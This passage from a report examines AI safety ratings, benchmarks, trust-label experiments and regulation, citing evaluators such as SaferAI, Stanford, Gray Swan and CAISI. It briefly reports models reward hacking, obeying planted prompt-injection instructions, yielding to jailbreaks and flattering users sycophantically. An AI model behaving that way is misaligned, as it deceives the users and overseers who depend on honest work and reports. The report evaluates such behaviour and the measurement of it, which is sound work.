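But Current Harms is also an imperfect measure of safety. Some of the tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entries *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* list two of HELM Safety's prompt sets as saturated, which generally means that the leading models all score near the top. The institute treats good benchmark results as a minimum, and its reviewers marked companies down for lawsuits and reported incidents. Those are real harms, or at least serious allegations, but a company with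 hundreds of millions of users will tend to have more of them than an equally careful company with few users.

Reviewers tend to assume the worst when a company publishes little. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for Risk Assessment, and the institute explains that they offered little or nothing to assess. The sceptical reader in the unravelling argument would treat silence the same way. The drawback is that an F doesn't show whether a company's practices are dangerous or it published too little to assess. An official choosing which companies to inspect might reasonably visit both kinds, but a customer choosing a model would want to know the reason for the grade.

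Reviewers didn't apply the rule uniformly. When they looked for retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things, and it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law. It says that Z.ai's rating reflects those regulations more than the company's own leadership on safety.

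Mistral, which releases open-weight models that anyone can download, modify and run, objects to the approach itself. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argues that the index penalises such models because the businesses using them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also says open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and got no response to the survey. The missing response helps explain the thin evidence, but it doesn't answer Mistral's argument about open models.

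Mistral is right about some indicators. One gives credit for preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is far harder once they have the weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they scored well above Mistral on Current Harms. Outside scrutiny is also limited. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for releasing the weights of its Mistral 3 models while keeping the training data secret.

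Another complaint is that the grades reflect the panel's outlook. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its worries. Readers who do not share them can leave out Existential Safety and average the other five domains. This raises Anthropic from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+, but the top four companies stay in the same order. This rough check suggests that the panel's outlook affects how bad the industry looks more than which companies lead it, though it may also have influenced grades in the other domains.

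### Three other designs

SaferAI, a non-profit, scores something much narrower, the written safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

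These percentages look harsher than the institute's letters because they compare each company's framework with what SaferAI would expect from a mature high-risk industry. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contains about a third of that, after weighting, not that its models are 34% safe. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Some of the lowest scores were in basic areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

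People who can't run tests can still check whether SaferAI's scores are fair. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the passage it rests on and their reasoning. A journalist could check a score in an afternoon, whereas nobody outside the institute can check a reviewer's confidential C-. But the scores cover only what companies promise in writing, and they reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. Companies with no framework can't be scored, which excludes four of the nine companies in the institute's index.

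Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a project that began in 2023, scores the transparency of 13 companies using 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, data and business. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The mean was 41, down 17 points in a year, partly because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

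IBM's score of 95 means that the company has disclosed a lot about its models. A company can earn a point for disclosing a practice even if the practice is poor, so an outsider cannot judge from the score whether the disclosures are reassuring. The score is still useful to anyone who plans to investigate further, and the project's name makes it harder to mistake the score for a safety grade.

The newest of the three designs does not use company documents. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores individual models on five evaluations. Four are existing public tests, and the fifth checks whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to get round its safeguards. The list of risks behind the index came from NVIDIA and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft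 Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect mark for refusing harmful ones. Artificial Analysis therefore also measures how often each model answers similar but harmless requests, and combines the two rates, giving more weight to refusals. The choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average where refusals count for two-thirds, B leads 88 to 87. If refusals count for three-quarters, A leads 89 to 88.

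The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons or the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context. It plans to add tests of harmful actions by models that use software tools. A high score is therefore good evidence about refusals but little evidence of what a model might do unprompted.

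Comparisons between companies depend heavily on whether models are tested with a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Developers often add one to the models they host. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where any such screening applies. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to judge misuse, but a hospital that buys an open-weight model through a hosted service with a good classifier may get more protection than the score suggests. Mistral's argument that customers add their own controls is therefore stronger against these scores than against the institute's governance grades.

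### Where the orderings agree

Anthropic does well in all the company rankings. It came first in the institute's index and in SaferAI's, and second among the six companies that Stanford has scored in every edition. The first two results are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence in its Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers decide the grades.

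xAI also gets similar verdicts from different directions, with a failing grade from the institute and joint last place at Stanford.

Which company counts as more transparent depends on what information the evaluators expect companies to disclose. The institute's panel gave OpenAI a B- for Information Sharing and Meta a D+, but on Stanford's measure, Meta came fifth and OpenAI sixth among the same six companies. Stanford's researchers give a lot of weight to training data and to basic facts about a model, such as its size, and OpenAI scored zero on the basic facts. The institute gives credit for engaging with AI laws and for publishing a description of how a model should behave, which OpenAI does.

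The reversal is even sharper for open-weight developers. In Stanford's scores, the five developers that release weights score higher on average than the eight that don't in every area. Their models often do worse on tests of behaviour. The safety testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results from 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. These findings are compatible because releasing weights lets outsiders inspect a model and also run it without the developer's protections.

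Gray Swan reports each hazard separately, and its results suggest that a single grade can hide large differences between hazards and between one developer's models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when a model cheats to get a good score on a task instead of doing it properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Among Google DeepMind's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

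The difference between two Gemini models on reward hacking is far more useful to a buyer than Google DeepMind's overall C. A bank that wants software to process emails from strangers should care most about prompt injection, while a firm that wants an agent to write code unsupervised should care more about reward hacking. A company grade is more relevant to questions about how the developer is run.

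### How the press reported the grades

Unlike the imaginary headline about Halden, which praised the winner, several real headlines in July 2026 were about the failure of the whole industry. Axios led with companies retreating from their safety pledges. The South African broadcaster eNCA ran *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, and the trade site eWeek ran *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. None of the three headlines names a company, so someone who read only the headlines would have had little reason to trust Anthropic more. The headlines fairly reflected the findings, in which the institute stressed that even the leaders fall well short.

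The ranks were reported less accurately. An AFP story carried by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the institute's table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. eNCA ran the same text with the same mistake, which suggests that AFP made it. A reader would conclude that DeepSeek had beaten Alibaba Cloud, when DeepSeek had failed with barely half Alibaba's score. An attentive reader could have noticed a problem, because the same story puts xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek and Mistral. But few people read a wire story that closely, and a buyer who copied the ranks into a file would have had no reason to check them.

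AFP also reported that all nine companies were failing to deal with existential threats. Six got an F in that domain, but Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. The institute's reviewers did call the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", so the error is smaller than it looks, but AFP left out the only differences the reviewers found between companies in that domain.

News coverage kept some of the caveats. AFP reported that the reviewers relied on public data and information from the companies. Axios listed the four companies that had not returned the survey, described the panel's leanings and quoted Mistral's objection at length. eWeek warned most plainly, saying that the grades are averages of expert opinion, not audit results, and that a good mark for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave.

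Neither AFP nor Axios mentioned that the institute has to assume official reports are truthful. They also left out the decimal scores, so their readers learned that Meta had climbed two places but couldn't see that it would have done so even with an unchanged score.

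## How do users respond to labels, scores and rankings?

A reader who learned in July 2026 that Anthropic had come first with a C+ could reasonably have trusted the company more, because it led its rivals, or less, because a C+ is a mediocre mark. Most experiments on how people respond to published assessments have tested a simpler case. Researchers describe an AI system, usually an imaginary one, with or without a certification label, and ask participants how much they trust it. A certification label is a simple mark showing users that a system has met stated requirements. There is little evidence that findings about labels on systems also apply to trust in a company such as Anthropic.

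### What a label adds to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues used a real label that a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services. To get the label, a company requests an audit. Outside auditors check 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a separate committee of experts reviews the auditors' report.

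The researchers surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the census by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each system and how willing they were to use it. They then read about the label, answered questions on it, and rated the same systems again, this time knowing that both had earned it.

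With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 at high stakes and from 67 to 73 at low stakes. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. But the study had no control group that rated the systems twice without a label. Participants had also just told the researchers how important the label's criteria were to them, so they could easily guess the purpose of the second round of questions, which may explain some of the increase.

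Whether labels raise trust more at high stakes depends on how the effect is measured. Trust rose by 9.1 points at high stakes and 6.6 at low stakes, but individual changes also varied more at high stakes. Dividing each increase by that variation makes the effects on trust almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.50. The effect on willingness to use is still larger at high stakes, at 0.48 compared with 0.27.

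De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, dealt with the control problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. They ran three studies and measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is a feeling that it means well, measured by agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", where MyJob is an imaginary system that screens job applications. The simple label was a plain emblem, and the detailed one also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The table shows how many points each label added to the average rating.

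| Study | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Every effect is positive, and listing the principles helped, but the sizes of the effects are much less consistent. The simple label had about twice the effect in the second study as in the first, although both used the same scenario and recruitment method. In the third study, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by less than a third as much as before, and intention to use by about a quarter as much.

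The third study is the best guide to the general public because the researchers recruited participants to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants in the first two came through social media and direct messages, and nearly half were students. A gain of 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale is still substantial for a small picture and a paragraph of explanation. But De Almeida and colleagues did not check whether participants had understood the label, and they acknowledge that its novelty may have contributed to the gain.

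People can take a label to mean something other than what the auditors checked. Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven indicated that its definition of security matched their own, but only two said so about "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures would lead to "blind trust". This worry was reasonable because the label's reliability criteria concern matters such as keeping the service running. A patient who trusts a diagnostic system more because of this label may assume that its diagnoses are accurate, which the audit did not establish.

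### Why some labels had no effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which trust seals mostly made no difference to participants' trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general, which could explain some of this pattern, but other evidence suggests that the issuer matters a great deal.

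Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran two conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. Participants judged imaginary options that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The choice of certifying organisation mattered most. How often the organisation repeated the check and which criteria it used mattered moderately, while certification by the company itself had almost no effect. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, likewise wanted "something centralized" so that not everyone could invent a label.

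This could explain why the labels in the first group of experiments worked. Scharowski and colleagues told participants about the foundation and its audit. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues described a specialist foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group. These descriptions gave participants a reason to trust the issuer as well as the label.

A credible issuer isn't always enough, however. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through their bank. Three groups had an automated advisor. The first was told nothing more about it, the second was told that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and the third was told that it had been formally verified. A comparison group had a certified human advisor.

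Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input. In this study, it guaranteed that the advisor would take the client's preferences into account, for instance by never recommending a risky portfolio to a risk-averse client. Ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so Tausch and colleagues expected people to trust the verified advisor most, followed by the certified one.

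Neither form of assurance had much effect on trust, on how dependable the advisor seemed or on how much imaginary money people invested. The assurances affected only how well participants thought they understood the advisor. The median investment was 65,000 euros with the verified advisor, compared with 50,000, but this difference is only descriptive. It is a reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't show that a proof changes what people do without changing what they say.

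The proof was the strongest evidence in any of these experiments, and it had almost no effect on the people it was meant to reassure. Laypeople can't follow the proof, just as they can't inspect the system. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants wanted verification the most, even though verification seals were the ones they understood least. People may want the strongest available assurance without being able to recognise it. If so, a company that pays for more rigorous testing can't count on lay customers to notice.

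Another possible explanation is that labels raise trust only among people who start out doubtful. According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski's team suggested this for its own result, borrowing the idea of a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing. It would also fit the Swiss survey, but trust in high-stakes systems both started 17 points lower and rose more there, so the effects of stakes and prior trust are hard to separate.

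De Almeida and colleagues' third study offers some evidence against both explanations. Half of the participants judged systems that screen applicants for jobs or degrees, and the other half judged systems that recommend music or television series. Participants saw more at stake in screening and had less cognitive trust in unlabelled screening systems. Yet the label raised trust by about the same amount for both kinds of system. The difference in starting trust was only about 6% of the scale, compared with 17% in Switzerland, so the study does not rule out a threshold beyond which the label's effect would change.

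The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference in results. Most people say they want labels when researchers ask them directly. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label, and Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors rated professional certification as very important. But the label added fewer than ten points out of 100 when the same Swiss participants rated particular systems, and Tausch and colleagues found no reliable effect when they asked people to commit imaginary money.

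### What people say and what they do

Warnings show a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants chatted for eight turns with a sycophantic AI system (one that tends to flatter and agree) about a real dilemma in their own relationships. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of such systems.

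The plain notice had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered participants' moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. A drop of 0.18 would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. But the warnings had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed participants, who felt just as understood by it, so measuring only trust would have made the warnings seem more effective.

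People can make good use of published information when it bears directly on a choice they are making. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a small market in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad and what participants could see about them. Some participants saw no information about the systems, some saw each system's accuracy score, and one group also saw a data-quality score.

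Participants given no information delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned slowly. Those who saw accuracy scores avoided bad systems at high rates. They delegated no more often than before but chose better systems when they did. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

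Even participants who could see both scores delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. Increased use is therefore not a reliable test of a good disclosure, and people who don't use a good system may still have understood its score.

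These scores were far easier to use than a safety grade because they were true, concerned the task at hand, and put all ten systems on the same scale. A company's C+ does not help a customer decide whether a particular model is safe for a particular job. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant scores improve choices, but it shows little about grades that combine policies, lawsuits and test results.

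### When a certified system performs badly

Most people who see a label will later use the product, and their own experience may then matter more than the label. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. In the experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and the researchers varied whether the system was certified and how reliable it was.

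Before use, participants trusted certified systems more (an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19) and planned to be less vigilant with them (3.67 against 3.87). After use, certification no longer directly affected either trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability influenced both most strongly. Tausch and colleagues found a similar pattern among robo-advisor customers. Certification and proof hardly changed the customers' ratings of the advisor, but being told that their investment had succeeded or failed changed those ratings substantially.

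Certification also made participants more disappointed when a system performed badly, because the system fell further short of what they expected. That disappointment reduced their trust. A developer with an unreliable product may therefore gain customers from a certificate but disappoint them more. This gives developers some reason to avoid certificates that their products can't live up to, if customers can see the failures.

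Certification had a more favourable effect on how people used the advice. When systems were unreliable, it led participants to follow correct advice more often, perhaps because it discouraged them from dismissing all of the system's advice. But people who follow all advice more readily will also follow more of the correct advice, so this gain alone does not show that certification helped participants tell good advice from bad.

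Safety is a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge it even after using the product, so they may never get the kind of experience that wiped out the effect of certification in this experiment. The initial increase in trust could then persist, and so could the drop in vigilance. In the models of Bashir and colleagues, that drop led developers to cut corners.

### How people judge a system without a label

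Most AI systems have no label, so the effect of labelling depends partly on how people interpret a missing label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low, while others had no label.

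Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and participants would pay more for a product with a better colour. Pfeuffer described the seven criteria behind the label but not how they combined into a colour, and she deliberately left out the thresholds. Participants therefore responded strongly to an overall rating they could not interpret precisely, as readers of a letter grade must also do.

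Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. This is too generous if developers choose whether to display labels, because a developer expecting a red label can get a yellow rating by showing nothing. It would be sensible if labels were missing at random. Many receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were also too generous when information was withheld. Pfeuffer argues for mandatory labels partly for this reason.

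De Almeida and colleagues found that people were somewhat more suspicious of a system without a certification label if they had also seen one with a label. In their third study, all participants judged a system that they were told had not received a label. Those who had also judged a labelled system rated the unlabelled one lower than those who had judged only unlabelled systems, at 3.92 versus 4.21 for cognitive trust and 3.03 versus 3.32 for intention to use. Affective trust did not differ reliably between the groups.

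Among participants who saw the label, the labelled system led the unlabelled one by about one point on intention to use, whereas the same two systems were almost level when neither had a label. Roughly two-thirds of the difference came from higher ratings of the labelled system and one-third from lower ratings of the other, even though nothing about the unlabelled system had changed. A small developer that cannot afford an audit, or is waiting for one, could lose customers in the same way without being any less careful.

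The penalty for having no certificate was small, about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It might well be smaller in a real market, because few companies announce that they have no certificate. A developer whose model would fail an audit could still find it worthwhile to skip the audit.

### Professional readers

People who work with AI know more about the weaknesses of published results, but they don't necessarily ignore those results. *The Trust Paradox* reports interviews with eight researchers about how they choose between models. They used leaderboards despite distrusting them, but relied mainly on their peers.

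A researcher can consistently rely on both a leaderboard and colleagues' advice, for example by using the leaderboard to cut a hundred models down to five and then asking colleagues which of the five has worked for them. The ranking only has to be roughly right for the first step. Colleagues can also report problems that no benchmark covers, though their advice is not independent of the ranking if they found the model on the same leaderboard.

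*More than Marketing?* draws on interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. Interviewees generally treated benchmarks as a sign of relative differences between models. Academics mostly found them suitable for tracking research progress, but people who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions, because the benchmarks had unclear goals or did not reflect real use. The hospital manager considering Halden's model has a similar problem, because nobody has tested it on patients' letters.

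These groups are small, and interviewees may describe themselves as more sceptical than they are. Someone who dismisses benchmarks as marketing may still shortlist the three models with the highest scores. To find out whether scores influence choices, researchers would have to observe purchases or give professionals files that differ only in the published score.

Even experts can misjudge uncertain results. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance improved radiologists' decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but the radiologists failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. Published safety results are nearly always uncertain, and a buyer usually knows much less about AI evaluation than a radiologist knows about scans.

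One remedy is to present the uncertainty with the result. Evaluation Cards, a reporting format that draws on interviews with practitioners, display warnings alongside a model's scores so that readers don't have to find the problems themselves. In this format, Halden's card could have flagged the crashed tool next to the 12%. It is unclear whether such warnings change decisions. The warnings about sycophantic AI were plainly worded and appeared while people were using it, but they still affected people's ratings more than the AI's influence on them. Warnings could work better for professionals comparing models before a purchase, who have more time and more reason to act on them.

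### From the system to the company

A certificate that raises trust in a model may not also benefit the company behind it. Pfeuffer's experiment comes closest to testing whether it does. After participants had seen all the products, she showed them the brand logos again and asked them to rate each one. The colour of the label had made no difference to these ratings. Her data were about 25 times more likely if labels had no effect on the brand than if they had one.

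This is good evidence about Pfeuffer's experiment but a weak guide to real companies. The brands were 16 made-up words. Each logo appeared with a product only once, and participants had to remember which colour had gone with it. Pfeuffer notes that a single pairing is rarely enough to change how people feel about a brand, and proposes repeating the experiment with several. People who use ChatGPT every day already associate it with OpenAI, so news about the model could affect their opinion of the company far more easily.

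In conjoint experiments by Kahdan and colleagues, participants judging high-risk uses found a certificate for the AI application itself more trustworthy than one for the company's development process or its overall management of AI. For low-risk uses, certification of the company's wider management system seemed to work best. People apparently distinguish between a good company and a good product. If the same holds for safety grades, a company's C+ will reassure customers less about high-risk uses, where they most need reassurance, than about other uses.

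Grades for organisations can change behaviour in other industries. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the ones with better grades. Public report cards in healthcare also affected patients' choices, though some providers responded by selecting which patients they treated. But a hygiene grade describes conditions in the place where the customer will eat, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade AI companies largely on documents. Customers have to guess how those documents relate to the model they are using.

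A direct test would show people a real company's grades. Anthropic would be convenient because it has several accurate marks that create very different impressions. The institute gave it a C+ and ranked it first of nine, while SaferAI scored its safety framework at 34%. Researchers could show one group the C+, a second the rank and a third the 34%, without deceiving anyone. A fourth group would see the C+ with a note that the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and a fifth would see no mark.

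To avoid the main weakness of the Swiss survey, the researchers should assign people to the groups at random and ask their opinion of the company a week beforehand. Afterwards, they should ask separately whether its models are reliable for a given task and whether the company would disclose an embarrassing test result. They should also ask about a rival that none of the material mentioned, to see whether the grade affected opinions of that company too. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the sycophancy experiment (0.18 standard deviations), they would need about 480 people in each group, or 2,400 in all. Repeating the test with xAI, which got an F, would show whether a bad grade lowers trust more than a good rank raises it.

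The study also needs to measure behaviour. Participants could do a paid task with help from the company's model and decide how much of their pay to spend on checking its answers. If those who saw "first of nine" spent less on checking than those who saw "34%", the presentation would have changed their behaviour, since both are accurate and describe the same company.

Even then, the researchers would know only whether trust had moved, not whether it had moved by the right amount. To find out, they could add an imaginary developer for which the right level of trust is known. They would tell half of the participants that its model had passed a safety test on its only attempt, and the other half that the developer had been allowed up to five attempts and had published only a pass. They would also have to explain the pass rates from the earlier example. Given those rates, the first group should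 put the chance that the developer is careful at 64%, and the second group at 51%. If both groups gave the same figure, they would be trusting the announcement without considering how the developer had obtained the pass.

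## How do regulators use results they cannot check?

Unlike ordinary users, officials can demand documents, fine a company that lies, and sometimes test a model themselves. They also have more uses for a test result. They may accept it as proof that a company has obeyed the law, restrict a model because of it, or use it to compare developers or reassure the public.

### Results as proof of compliance

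The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws for large developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rules | In force | What the public sees | What officials also receive | Must an outsider check? |
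|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Summaries, where they help to manage a serious risk | The full safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports | Usually, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | No, but the company must describe any outside testing |
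| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Disclosures similar to those in the other two states | Incident reports | Yes, every year from 2028 |

EU officials see the most. A developer that follows the Code must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, at least five randomly chosen transcripts from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. These transcripts could reveal that a tool crashed in nine of the 100 tasks in the hacking test that Halden, the imaginary developer, ran on its model. Five random transcripts have about a 38% chance of including at least one of those nine tasks, and 30 have about a 97% chance. Officials can therefore learn a lot without repeating the test, but somebody has to read the transcripts and recognise a crash.

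California's officials would get little more information about that test than the public does. They would probably learn about the crashes only if an employee told them, which is one reason the law protects whistleblowers. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find the crashed tool by examining the tests, but might miss it if the audit only confirmed that Halden ran the tests it promised.

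California, New York and the EU have the three sets of rules with published penalties for false statements, and all three treat lying as an offence in itself. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company for incomplete or false information, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

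The wording matters in a case like Halden's, where the claim that the model solved 12% of the tasks is true. A Californian prosecutor would have to argue that leaving out the crashes made the claim misleading, while an EU official who had asked for the full results could simply call the answer incomplete. In both places, someone would first have to notice the omission. If California caught one such statement in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000.

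A filing can also be honest and complete without showing that a model is safe. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish its own framework and follow it. An official can check whether Halden added safeguards when its model solved 15 tasks, as its framework requires, without knowing whether 15 is a sensible threshold.

### What has to be true before a failed test means a safe model?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a test result supports a claim about safety only if certain assumptions hold. If they don't, an official can draw conclusions only about that specific test.

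They identify three assumptions behind evaluations of an existing model: that the testers considered every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good enough substitutes for the dangerous tasks that a model which fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

To predict whether a developer's next model will have dangerous abilities, companies look for "precursor" abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability might not need the precursor, or might arrive at the same time. Even if it comes later, testers have to run their tests often enough to find the precursor before the dangerous ability appears, and nobody can reliably predict how long that gap will be.

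Suppose an official wants to get from "Halden's model failed the hacking test" to "Halden's model is safe to release". The official has to accept five things:

1. The model really fell short. It solved 12 tasks and the threshold is 15, so it would have reached the threshold by solving just three of the nine tasks in which the tool crashed.
2. Halden's testers got as much out of the model as attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more than the public gets, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. Halden's testers had four days and one software set-up.
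3. A model that can't solve these tasks can't help with a real attack. The tasks involve breaking into a computer system from start to finish. A criminal might need help with only one step, such as writing a convincing email to an employee.
4. Hacking is the only serious danger, or other tests have covered the rest. The hacking result says nothing about biological weapons.
5. The released model is the one that Halden tested, and it will stay that way. Customers may connect it to new tools, and thieves who steal it can remove its safeguards.

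An official who is 90% sure of each of the five steps, and who treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five hold. To be 95% sure of all five, the official would have to be about 99% sure of each. These percentages measure the strength of the argument, which is all the official has to go on, rather than the safety of the model. A model may be harmless even if its testers were careless.

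Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. They say development should stop if the justifications are inadequate or the tests reveal unacceptable danger. They think developers could eventually justify the assumptions about human misuse, but they see no current way to justify those about a model acting on its own.

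That makes the proposal much more drastic than a disclosure rule. If nobody can justify the assumptions about autonomous models, the rule would halt the development of any system that regulators consider high-risk. Supporters would say that developers should bear the burden of proof because the harm could be catastrophic. Opponents would say that no industry could meet such a standard, and that a company should not have to stop work because testing is an immature science. Regulators could adopt the list of assumptions without the automatic halt. An official who had Halden's answers to the five points above would know which questions to ask, even if they lacked the skill to judge every reply.

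### Comparing American and Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents running on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted.

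Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said CAISI's findings on DeepSeek showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is the clearest documented case of an official relying on a published comparison. But Australia cannot have relied on the findings when it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, seven months before CAISI published them.

The software developer Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no hidden backdoor, spyware or data theft. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads only the word "risks" in the title of CAISI's report, but it doesn't rebut the findings, since criminals can misuse or hijack a model without its maker's help.

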